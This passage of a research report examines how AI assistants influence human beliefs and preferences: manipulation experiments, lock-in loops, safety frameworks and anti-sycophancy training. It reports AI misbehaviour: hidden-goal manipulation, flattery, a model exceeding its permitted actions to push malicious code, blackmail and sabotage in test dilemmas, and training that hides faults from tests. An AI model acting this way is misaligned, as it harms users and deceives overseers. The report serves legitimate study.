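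Science may be narrowing too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites work by Hao and others, which found that researchers who used AI published more and were cited more, while the range of topics studied shrank. AI may have caused the narrowing, or researchers may have adopted it first in fields that were already crowded.

### Models that learn from their own influence

An AI model's slant could reinforce itself if later models learn from people whom earlier models influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could fix a whole population in a false belief, much as an outdated assistant can keep one person tied to old values. In their model, the danger arises because the same evidence is counted twice. Users treat the AI as an independent source even though it learned from them, and the AI treats their opinions as independent even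 though it influenced them.

Suppose *n* users each share their belief with an AI, which gives each one weight *a*. Each user then gives weight *b* to the AI's answer. After one trip round the loop, the old evidence comes back multiplied by

n × a × b

With 100 users and weights of 0.2, the result is 4. Whenever the result is above 1, the echo grows with every trip while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later observations and the group becomes certain of something false. If the result is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

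If weights don't shrink as the number of users grows, the model seems to make lock-in almost inevitable, since with a billion users even weights of 0.0001 would give a result of 10. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI divided a fixed total weight among its users, *n* would cancel out, and lock-in would depend on how much the AI and its users trusted each other. The model shows what would happen if they trusted each other too much, but it isn't evidence that they do.

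The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised their opinions, and on all four topics they converged near one extreme. They received no new outside evidence, so the simulation is a poor guide to how real people would behave.

The researchers also analysed over 800,000 real conversations from a free site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, and the trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a stricter analysis of the most active users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. A new version might also change what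 people use a chatbot for without changing their views.

Experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured one part of the loop more directly. People judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and the interaction made their judgements more biased. Whether such a bias then passes into later models and grows across a population is still conjecture.

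### Gradual disempowerment through culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, because AI replaces them in one role after another. The table applies their premises to culture.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Culture broadly serves people's interests, but nothing guarantees this | History shows that the guarantee is missing, since ideologies have driven people to genocide |
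| It serves them because they steer it deliberately and because it can't continue without them | Plausible but hard to test, because no culture has ever existed without human participation |
| As AI takes over writing, art and companionship, people's influence weakens | Experiments show that AI affects what people write, but not that people are losing control of culture |
| Where culture already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Training on approval can produce harmful flattery, but the claim about culture as a whole is conjecture |
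| Companies that gain from AI will use their wealth to influence opinion and policy, which weakens resistance | Companies already lobby, but nobody has measured a self-reinforcing cycle of this kind |
| The loss becomes effectively irreversible | Conjecture |

Culture might stop serving people if they no longer made it. If AI wrote every song, people would still choose which ones to play, but AI companions and recommendations would partly shape their tastes. Hayek's defence of advertising relied on people being exposed to rival influences, so it is weaker if the same few models write the advertisements, the reviews and the messages from friends.

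*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several AI assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than using one. However, Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in mostly the same directions, and never in significantly opposite ones. Rival models may add more variety where companies deliberately make different choices. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while its rivals usually complied.

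Users can also ask for a different tone, although many autocomplete tools don't let them. Tone is also hard to control. When Röttger and colleagues instructed the models to preserve the writer's position, the exaggeration fell only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and using reward models to choose the most faithful one cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's text to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, apparently in part because the text also sounded less confident and less clear. A company competing for users would therefore have little reason to offer this method.

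Finally, people may resist AI influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The warnings about biased autocomplete had no such effect. Perhaps people resist an opponent more readily than a bias in general, or a chatbot's argument more easily than a suggested ending to their own sentence. But people can only resist an influence they know about, and someone reading a neighbour's letter has no reason to suspect that an AI chose its arguments.

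## Measuring influence

People can't report an influence they never noticed, so researchers have to measure it some other way. Suppose a woman with savings in a cautious fund talks to an AI assistant about her pension and comes away preferring a riskier fund. To find out whether the assistant harmed her, a researcher would need to know what she would have chosen without it, whether she moved any money or only said she would, and whether she still preferred the riskier fund a year later. Even a loss wouldn't prove harm, because a sensible gamble can lose money and she might be glad she took it.

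Most persuasion experiments include a comparison group, but they measure opinions and end soon after the conversation. Few measure what people do, and hardly any measure whether people welcome the change.

### Nine experiments in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. The researchers ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between a stronger food supplement and one with fewer side effects. They then learned more about the subject and answered again.

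About a third of participants learned more by turning over six cards with short arguments. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In "non-explicit steering", the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the risky fund, and told it not to deceive anyone. In "explicit steering", they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments measured how much more a conversation influenced people than one-sided written arguments did. The model's effect could be larger compared with no information.

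Afterwards, participants could agree to sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also donate part of a bonus, invest it, or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this only at the end.

The table shows the share of each group with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. People "changed sides" if they started opposed to what the cards or model favoured and ended up agreeing with it. They "hardened" if they started neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

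| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
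| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both kinds of steering changed more minds than the cards and led more people to invest their bonus. In policy, both changed opinions and increased signatures, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, neither had a detectable effect on what people did. Explicit steering got more people to change sides than the cards did, while non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's existing views than the cards did.

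Some of this contrast comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and hardened 58% of views, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and hardened only 17%. The same conversation would therefore look more powerful in finance, where it was compared with weaker cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards kept it close to the information in its instructions.

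Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, although their views on both hardened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to harden their views on policy and to donate. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who saw only the cards, so they don't show whether the AI affected Indian participants more or less than the others. The policies and the value of the bonus also varied between countries.

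The experiments measured behaviour as well as opinion, which is an advance, but the researchers did not check later whether the changes lasted. They also could not ethically cause serious harm, so they used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for it. By that measure, moving a saver into a safe fund counts the same as moving her into a risky one. The experiment with sponsored books came closer to measuring whether people welcomed the influence, because readers could reconsider after learning which books had sponsors.

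### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, meaning how much people change after talking to it. To measure propensity, they had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
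- casting doubt on other sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet 49% of people changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

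An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Two versions of an assistant each try to move 100 cautious savers into a risky fund. The first uses ordinary arguments, and 60 people switch. The second uses the same arguments but also tells half the savers that they will be poor in old age unless they act now. This frightens six more people into switching, but it also annoys six who would otherwise have switched and now don't, so the total is still 60.

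The second version looks far more manipulative than the first if we only read the conversations, but the two look equal if we only count switches. Both assessments are right about what they measure. The second version tried to frighten 50 people out of thinking clearly, which is a process harm even though it gained nothing overall.

In the real conversations, some tactics also seemed to backfire. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered the model maligning a group or casting doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. The model may also have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already refusing.

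Manipulative tactics may still work despite this finding. The margin of error in the policy experiments allows for a true advantage of nearly 10 percentage points for explicit steering. In the health experiments, explicit steering raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, but the researchers did not count tactics there. The count is also uncertain because the judge model was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human reviewers on only 57% of a harder set that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

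A high score on a test that examines only a model's output is a good reason to fix the model, but a low score is not evidence that it has little influence. None of the eight tactics covers leaving out an inconvenient fact, so the assistant that praised leasing a car without mentioning the mileage limit could score zero. A chatbot that sold sponsored books by adding mild caveats to all the others could also score zero.

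### Benchmarks and simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automated tests. The simplest are benchmarks, which send every model the same prompts and grade the replies. DarkBench, which Kran and others published in 2025, tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. Another benchmark, PersuSafety, measures whether a model refuses to carry out unethical persuasion.

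A benchmark can be run on every new version of a model, and it makes different companies' models easy to compare. But DarkBench grades single replies, so it can't detect a companion chatbot that becomes possessive after three weeks. It also has no human participants, so a company can use it to find out whether its model flatters people, but not whether the flattery changes their beliefs or decisions, such as whether to borrow against a house.

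Simulated users make longer conversations possible. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play people who varied in expertise and resistance to persuasion. With these users, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than double the rates with real people. When the researchers told the model being tested only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%.

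The simulation therefore ranked the two kinds of steering correctly but greatly overstated how often real participants would encounter manipulation. The simulated users probably behaved differently from real ones, and the researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions because nobody could get hurt. This safety makes simulations useful for testing, for instance, how a model treats someone in a mental health crisis, but a simulated user's change of mind is only a prediction of how a real person would respond.

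### Predicting changes in belief

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can predict real changes of mind. For their dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated it again. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that served a company, such as making the user more dependent or getting more personal data. In others it had a hidden aim that served the user, or no hidden aim.

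The researchers then scored every conversation with methods that earlier studies had developed to detect manipulation or judge persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model was, had a correlation of 0.14. This supports the distinction between propensity and efficacy, although most of the methods were designed to spot tactics, not to predict their effect.

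Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. Across four models, the correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Even the best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of just under 16 points, because that is how much people's ratings moved on average. Llama-3.1-70B, another of the four models, had a slightly larger average error than that.

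Part of the correlation may also come from the initial rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding details about people's personality and background made no consistent difference to the predictions. Like the DeepMind experiments, PUPPET measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. The predictions are too inaccurate to replace asking people, but a company could use them to decide which conversations to examine first.

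### Conversation logs

Company logs record what happens outside the laboratory and are particularly useful for finding rare harms. The privacy-preserving study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found severe potential to distort someone's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, an experiment in which 10,101 people each had one conversation would include about eight such conversations.

Conversation logs have no comparison group. If a man grows more suspicious of his colleagues over the course of 40 conversations, the assistant may have encouraged him, or his colleagues may have started treating him worse, and the log can't show which. It also ends when he closes the app, so it can't show whether he resigned from his job.

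Regulators are nonetheless interested in this kind of evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use models in practice.

### The British approach

The UK government's AI Security Institute has one of the largest research programmes on influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by its researcher Anna Gausen, divides influence into three abilities. It defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, persuasion as directly convincing someone to believe or do something, and relationship-seeking as encouraging people to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

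Each ability needs its own kind of experiment. To study deception, the institute had 16,000 people play games in which they had a reason to keep a secret if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. The institute studied persuasion in the experiments with nearly 77,000 people and relationship-seeking in the month-long study of warm and cold chatbots.

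Gausen points out that the three often occur together, since a model can use the trust it has built to make a lie more convincing. An experiment on one ability alone could miss this. The division also describes what a model can do, regardless of whether the result is harmful. For example, a warm chatbot that persuades a lonely man to join a walking group uses two of the three abilities.

A model may also influence someone to achieve another goal. According to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model working on a cybersecurity challenge that summer went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. A benchmark about sycophancy or politics would not have revealed this behavior.

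### Safety frameworks and the EU code

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the list to three categories and dropped persuasion.

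OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A finding that a new model was unusually persuasive no longer counted towards the framework's risk grades, though OpenAI kept some safeguards.

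The EU took a different view a few months later in its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks in their most capable models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

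OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet the EU code and a Californian law, covers harmful manipulation again. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The newer document sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It says monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

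That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, where much depends on who uses the model and how many accounts they control. It is weaker for a model that flatters or deceives ordinary users, because experiments can detect this before release, while monitoring detects it only after people have been exposed.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In the April 2026 version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then have to document why the model was safe enough before releasing it widely. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", and Google calls the threshold exploratory. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of such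 a model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

Google and OpenAI both focus on severe harm. Google classes manipulation as misuse, so a model that learned to flatter people without anyone misusing it would not fit that category well. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, but a gradual change in what a hundred million people want from their friends would not look like an incident.

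### Slow changes with no comparison group

Gradual changes in preferences are the hardest to measure, partly because they may be small in any one person. A common rule of thumb for the number of people an experiment needs in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.2, like the shift in opinion from biased autocomplete, needs about 400 people per group. An effect of 0.02, like the one in Facebook's experiment on mood, needs about 40,000. Keeping that many people in an experiment for several years would be extremely expensive.

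A deeper problem is that almost nobody is unaffected. People who never use a chatbot still read AI summaries in search results, see generated advertisements and talk to friends who use assistants. Suppose that over five years, assistants increase how much their users value job security by 6 points on some scale, and this influence spreads to non-users, who move by 4 points. A recession moves everyone by another 3. Users have then moved by 9 points and non-users by 7, so comparing the two groups gives a difference of 2 points, although assistants moved users by 6.

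A researcher would estimate the assistants' effect on users at 2 points by comparing the two groups, or at 9 points by comparing users with their own answers from five years earlier. The true effect is 6 points, but the researcher could not work that out from these data. Real non-users also differ from users in age, income and much else, which would further distort the comparison between the two groups.

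Companies could randomly give people different versions of an assistant for a year and compare their preferences. This would show whether one version changed people more than another, but any influence the versions shared would cancel out. Researchers could also pay people to give up assistants, as they did with Facebook. A month is probably too short for a slow change to reverse, and people willing to stop for three years would be unusual.

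Surveys of what people want now would at least give later researchers a baseline. They could measure changes from it and compare those changes across places that adopt AI assistants at different times. But they would still have to decide whether to judge a change by people's old priorities or their new ones.

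## Designing systems that respect users' judgement

A designer who can't decide whether people's old or new priorities should count could try to build a system that has no incentive to change those priorities. Some researchers instead accept that assistants will change people and want to control how. They propose collecting ratings later, asking users which changes they would welcome, restricting a model's methods, or making it less ready to agree with users. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, though mostly on small models and simple tasks.

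### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate steering can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. Ordinary training scores an action by all its consequences, including any reward that results from changing the person. A path-specific objective excludes the effect of that change by estimating how the person would have developed under some default action and calculating the reward as if she had developed that way.

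Suppose a news app shows a reader one story a day for two days. She clicks on gardening stories 30% of the time and on crime stories 20% of the time. But seeing a crime story today would make her anxious, so tomorrow she would click on crime stories 60% of the time.

| Story shown today | Expected clicks, ordinary objective | Expected clicks, path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
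| Crime | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

The path-specific objective removes the app's incentive to change the user, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. In this example, the app shows her gardening stories because it isn't rewarded for making her anxious. But if she had clicked on crime stories 35% of the time to begin with, the app would show her crime stories under either objective, and she would still become anxious.

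In one of the paper's experiments, a program tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the program can push them into the river. With ordinary training, the program learns to push. When the researchers treat the person's position as delicate, the program takes the long path, though it would use the short one if the person had ended up in the river by accident.

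Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, in which readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where unintended influence rarely does harm, a property they call stability and consider hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. This argument is less convincing when applied to someone who discusses politics mainly with one assistant.

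Designers applying the method to an assistant would need a simulated user they trusted, because no experiment can measure the path-specific effect over more than one step without extra assumptions. They would also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they included beliefs, an AI maths tutor rewarded for exam results would have no incentive to teach, since it can improve the results only by changing what pupils know.

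### Collecting ratings later

Ratings reward flattery partly because people give them before they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose having evaluators rate a conversation after seeing a simulated outcome, since waiting for real people to suffer from bad advice would be slow and unethical. A language model predicts what the user does next and what happens as a result. The prediction may be wrong, but the assistant can't make the predicted outcome better by lying, because the simulation ignores what the assistant said about the product. If a chatbot invents a feature for a television, for example, the simulated television still lacks that feature.

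The researchers trained small Llama models as shop assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. When the models were trained on immediate ratings from a simulated customer, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell. The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in one of the two ways. They scored the value of each outcome as −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

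| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally pleased at first, so the chatbot's honesty barely affected their initial satisfaction. But the test was easy, because each shopper had a stated requirement and a simple fact settled whether the product met it. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have known to blame a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. This resembles the case of the booking assistant that learned to discourage travel.

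Personal advice is harder, because it can change the person who later judges it. For example, the baker whose assistant called her business plan exceptional might immediately rate that reply 9 out of 10, and a candid reply saying she has underestimated the rent 6 (these ratings are invented). The flattery leads her to borrow against her house, and the bakery has a 70% chance of failing. She would later rate the flattery 2 if the bakery failed and 9 if it succeeded, for an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. The candid reply would lead her to a cheaper plan, and she would rate it 7 a year later.

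| When and how she judges | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9 | 6 |
| After a year, by her original standards | 4.1 | 7 |
| After a year, if the assistant has changed her standards | 8.3 | 7 |

In the last row, she has kept talking to the assistant all year, and every week it has told her that only timid people count money. She believes this by the time the bakery closes, so she still rates the original advice 8. The average becomes 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3, and training rewards flattery again. Waiting corrected her forecast, but it can't correct a standard that the assistant has changed. Final reward, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, has the same flaw.

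An evaluator who had never talked to the assistant would avoid this problem, but would have to decide for the baker whether her failure was worth it. A company could instead ask her at the start what she would count as failure. That seems reasonable for a one-year plan, but over ten years it would hold her to standards she may have had good reasons to give up.

### Asking which changes people want

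Ashton and Franklin argue that a system with no incentive to change people could still deny them changes they want. They say a system has to learn its users' meta-preferences to tell which changes are welcome. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A burger bar on the corner may change what a man wants for lunch but probably won't change his wish to be healthy. A serious illness might change that wish, though.

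They suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference as an anomaly. They ran no experiments. To ask for informed consent, a recommender or assistant would have to predict how it will change people, and the language models tested by Shen and colleagues were poor at predicting how people change.

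Requiring consent also gives the system an incentive to change users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they prefer. If an assistant may serve burgers only to people who are content to love burgers, it could gain by persuading the man that caring about his health is vanity. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this possibility and say that nobody knows how easily meta-preferences can be changed.

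Franklin and colleagues propose a new field, "preference science", which would draw on psychology, computer science, economics, marketing, philosophy and law to distinguish ordinary preference change from permissible change and from manipulation. In their preliminary framework, what people do, what they are able to do and the surroundings in which they choose all influence their preferences. The first two also affect each other. For example, a man who lets an assistant write all his letters gets less practice, so he finds writing harder, comes to dislike it and uses the assistant more, even though the assistant never discouraged him from writing.

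Researchers can use the framework to decide where to look, but it doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and it has so many arrows that almost any result could fit it. Companies could already follow one suggestion, the "sludge audit", which is a search for design features that push people against their own interests. For instance, an auditor might find that joining a companion app takes one tap but leaving it takes eleven.

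### Restricting the means

A rule about which methods an AI system may use to influence users doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are best. El-Sayed and colleagues list several ways to enforce such a rule, including instructions in the prompt, software that detects manipulative text, human feedback during training, and research that inspects a model's internal workings.

The first rule could require accuracy. This made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, though it could still mislead with true statements. A second rule could forbid companies from giving an assistant a purpose its users don't know about. An auditor who read the system prompt would have caught the chatbot that pushed sponsored books, but the prompt would not reveal that an assistant had learned from ratings to flatter its users.

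Detectors can flag guilt-tripping or false urgency, but this reveals little about how far people's beliefs will move. That limit matters less if the purpose is to prevent process harm, but it becomes more serious if a developer trains the model against the detector, because the model may then learn forms of pressure that the detector misses.

### Training against sycophancy

A model that agrees with users less often is not necessarily better. A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but reconsider when the user gives a good reason. A test that counted only how often a model backs down would give a perfect score to one that never reconsidered.

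*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests whether a model can resist pressure from users and still update on good evidence. The model weighs evidence about a hidden fact, and then a user disagrees. The disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as a reliable witness, and otherwise as pressure. Under pressure, a model with 7 billion parameters abandoned its answer 77% of the time. Training it only to resist worked, even against kinds of pressure absent from the training, but the model then updated on good evidence just 1% of the time.

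Their own method runs the model twice, once on the real message and once on a copy with the pressure removed. It then pushes the model's internal activity in the first run towards the answer from the second. In 300 test cases, the model resisted pressure and followed evidence essentially every time. But someone has to write the copy, which is difficult when one sentence contains both evidence and pressure, such as "I've been a nurse for 20 years and I've seen that dose kill a patient." A version that needs no copy resisted pressure 73% of the time and followed evidence 97% of the time.

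Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, changed the training reward to reduce sycophancy. They paired each question with two opposing sets of evidence and three levels of pressure from a supposed authority. The model earned reward for answering as it would have without the pressure and for following the evidence when the evidence changed. It lost reward for hedging and for echoing the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy in all five of the models they trained, and by up to 17 points on an outside test in which users hint at a wrong answer.

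The method uses the answer the model gives when it isn't under pressure as the standard, so it can reward a model that starts out wrong for staying wrong. The researchers also found that, without precautions, training led the model to give short, noncommittal replies, which avoid flattery but don't help users.

A good score after such training may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a different fault, in which Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They compared several sets of training examples.

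| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, where Claude behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where Claude also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

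Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is risky because it hides a fault without removing much of it. The advice examples looked nothing like the test, yet they fixed the fault with a small fraction of the data and gave the best overall result on a wider assessment. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution.

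This evidence about blackmail is only indirect evidence about flattery, such as telling a baker that her plan is exceptional. But Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added safety examples to their therapy chatbot's training. A developer who trains a model on quizzes with wrong hints should therefore also check how it responds in personal conversations, such as one with a user who is leaving her husband.

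Training on one subject sometimes improves a model's behaviour on others. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. After Anthropic added training on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and it improved on other subjects too. New versions of a model usually differ in many ways, so the relationship training may not explain all of the improvement. The figures would also exclude any kind of flattery that neither the classifier nor the copy of Claude that graded the training replies detected.

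Developers may have to address sycophancy before preference training, since Yang and colleagues found that most of it was already present by then. They also searched the training data of three open models for its source. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most consisted of example replies for the model to imitate. This doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy, but developers could test this by cleaning them up and checking whether sycophancy falls.

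Sycophancy may be hard to clean out of training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from another model's replies even when the data look neutral. Before using a reward model, developers can at least check whether it scores replies that agree with the user above replies that correct the user, as Shapira and colleagues did.

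### Assistants that help people decide

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that researchers can't judge an assistant by its replies alone, because a long relationship changes both what users want and how they rate the assistant. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to people's goals while allowing for how the user and the system influence each other. The corresponding failure, which they call "social reward hacking", occurs when a system uses social cues to win a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being.

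Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas and tie them to the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, which psychologists regard as basic to well-being. Consider a student who uses an AI assistant. The assistant could write tonight's essay or make her struggle through a draft and learn more (competence). After a year of its advice, she may not know which of her plans are really hers (autonomy). Its company may comfort her when she is lonely or make her less willing to put up with difficult friends (relatedness).

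One remedy the paper discusses is deliberate friction, such as asking the student for a first attempt before helping. It also calls for studies of real relationships, formal theories of influence, and tools that alert users to patterns they would not endorse on reflection. The paper is a research agenda and does not test these proposals, although its lead author later ran the month-long experiment with warm and cold chatbots. Friction will annoy or exclude people who need the help, such as a student with dyslexia, unless the assistant can tell who benefits from the friction.

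A gentler approach is to help people work out what they value. Suppose an employee is thinking of resigning. An assistant could ask what a good week at work looks like, point out that she has mentioned her colleagues six times and her salary once, and leave the decision to her. This could still steer her as much as advice would, because the assistant chooses what to ask and repeat, and Kanwal and Tran's review found that questions can shape the preferences they are meant to reveal. Researchers could test for this by randomly varying the order of the questions. If people who were asked about salary first resigned less often, the assistant would be influencing their decisions as well as clarifying their values.

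### Checks that users can make

Users can take steps themselves without waiting for companies to change their systems. Warnings and labels did little to counter the influence of biased autocomplete and sponsored books. Approaches that had users do something worked better, such as using a button to check health claims in the Penn State experiment or asking for a neutral table of flights.

Every claim in the health experiment was false, however, so it couldn't distinguish a button that helped people recognise errors from one that made them distrust everything. Yang and Yeung's stubborn model shows why that distinction matters. A better experiment would mix true and false claims and count how often people sorted them correctly. Even a perfect fact-checker would do little for someone whose AI companion makes her feel guilty about logging off, because she has no claim to check.

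### Choice and paternalism

Some people will object that users should get what they choose. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered participants a choice of chatbots, most picked the sycophantic one, and adults are free to choose flattering friends. Users also know things about their own lives that no designer does. Someone about to run a marathon may want encouragement rather than a review of her training.

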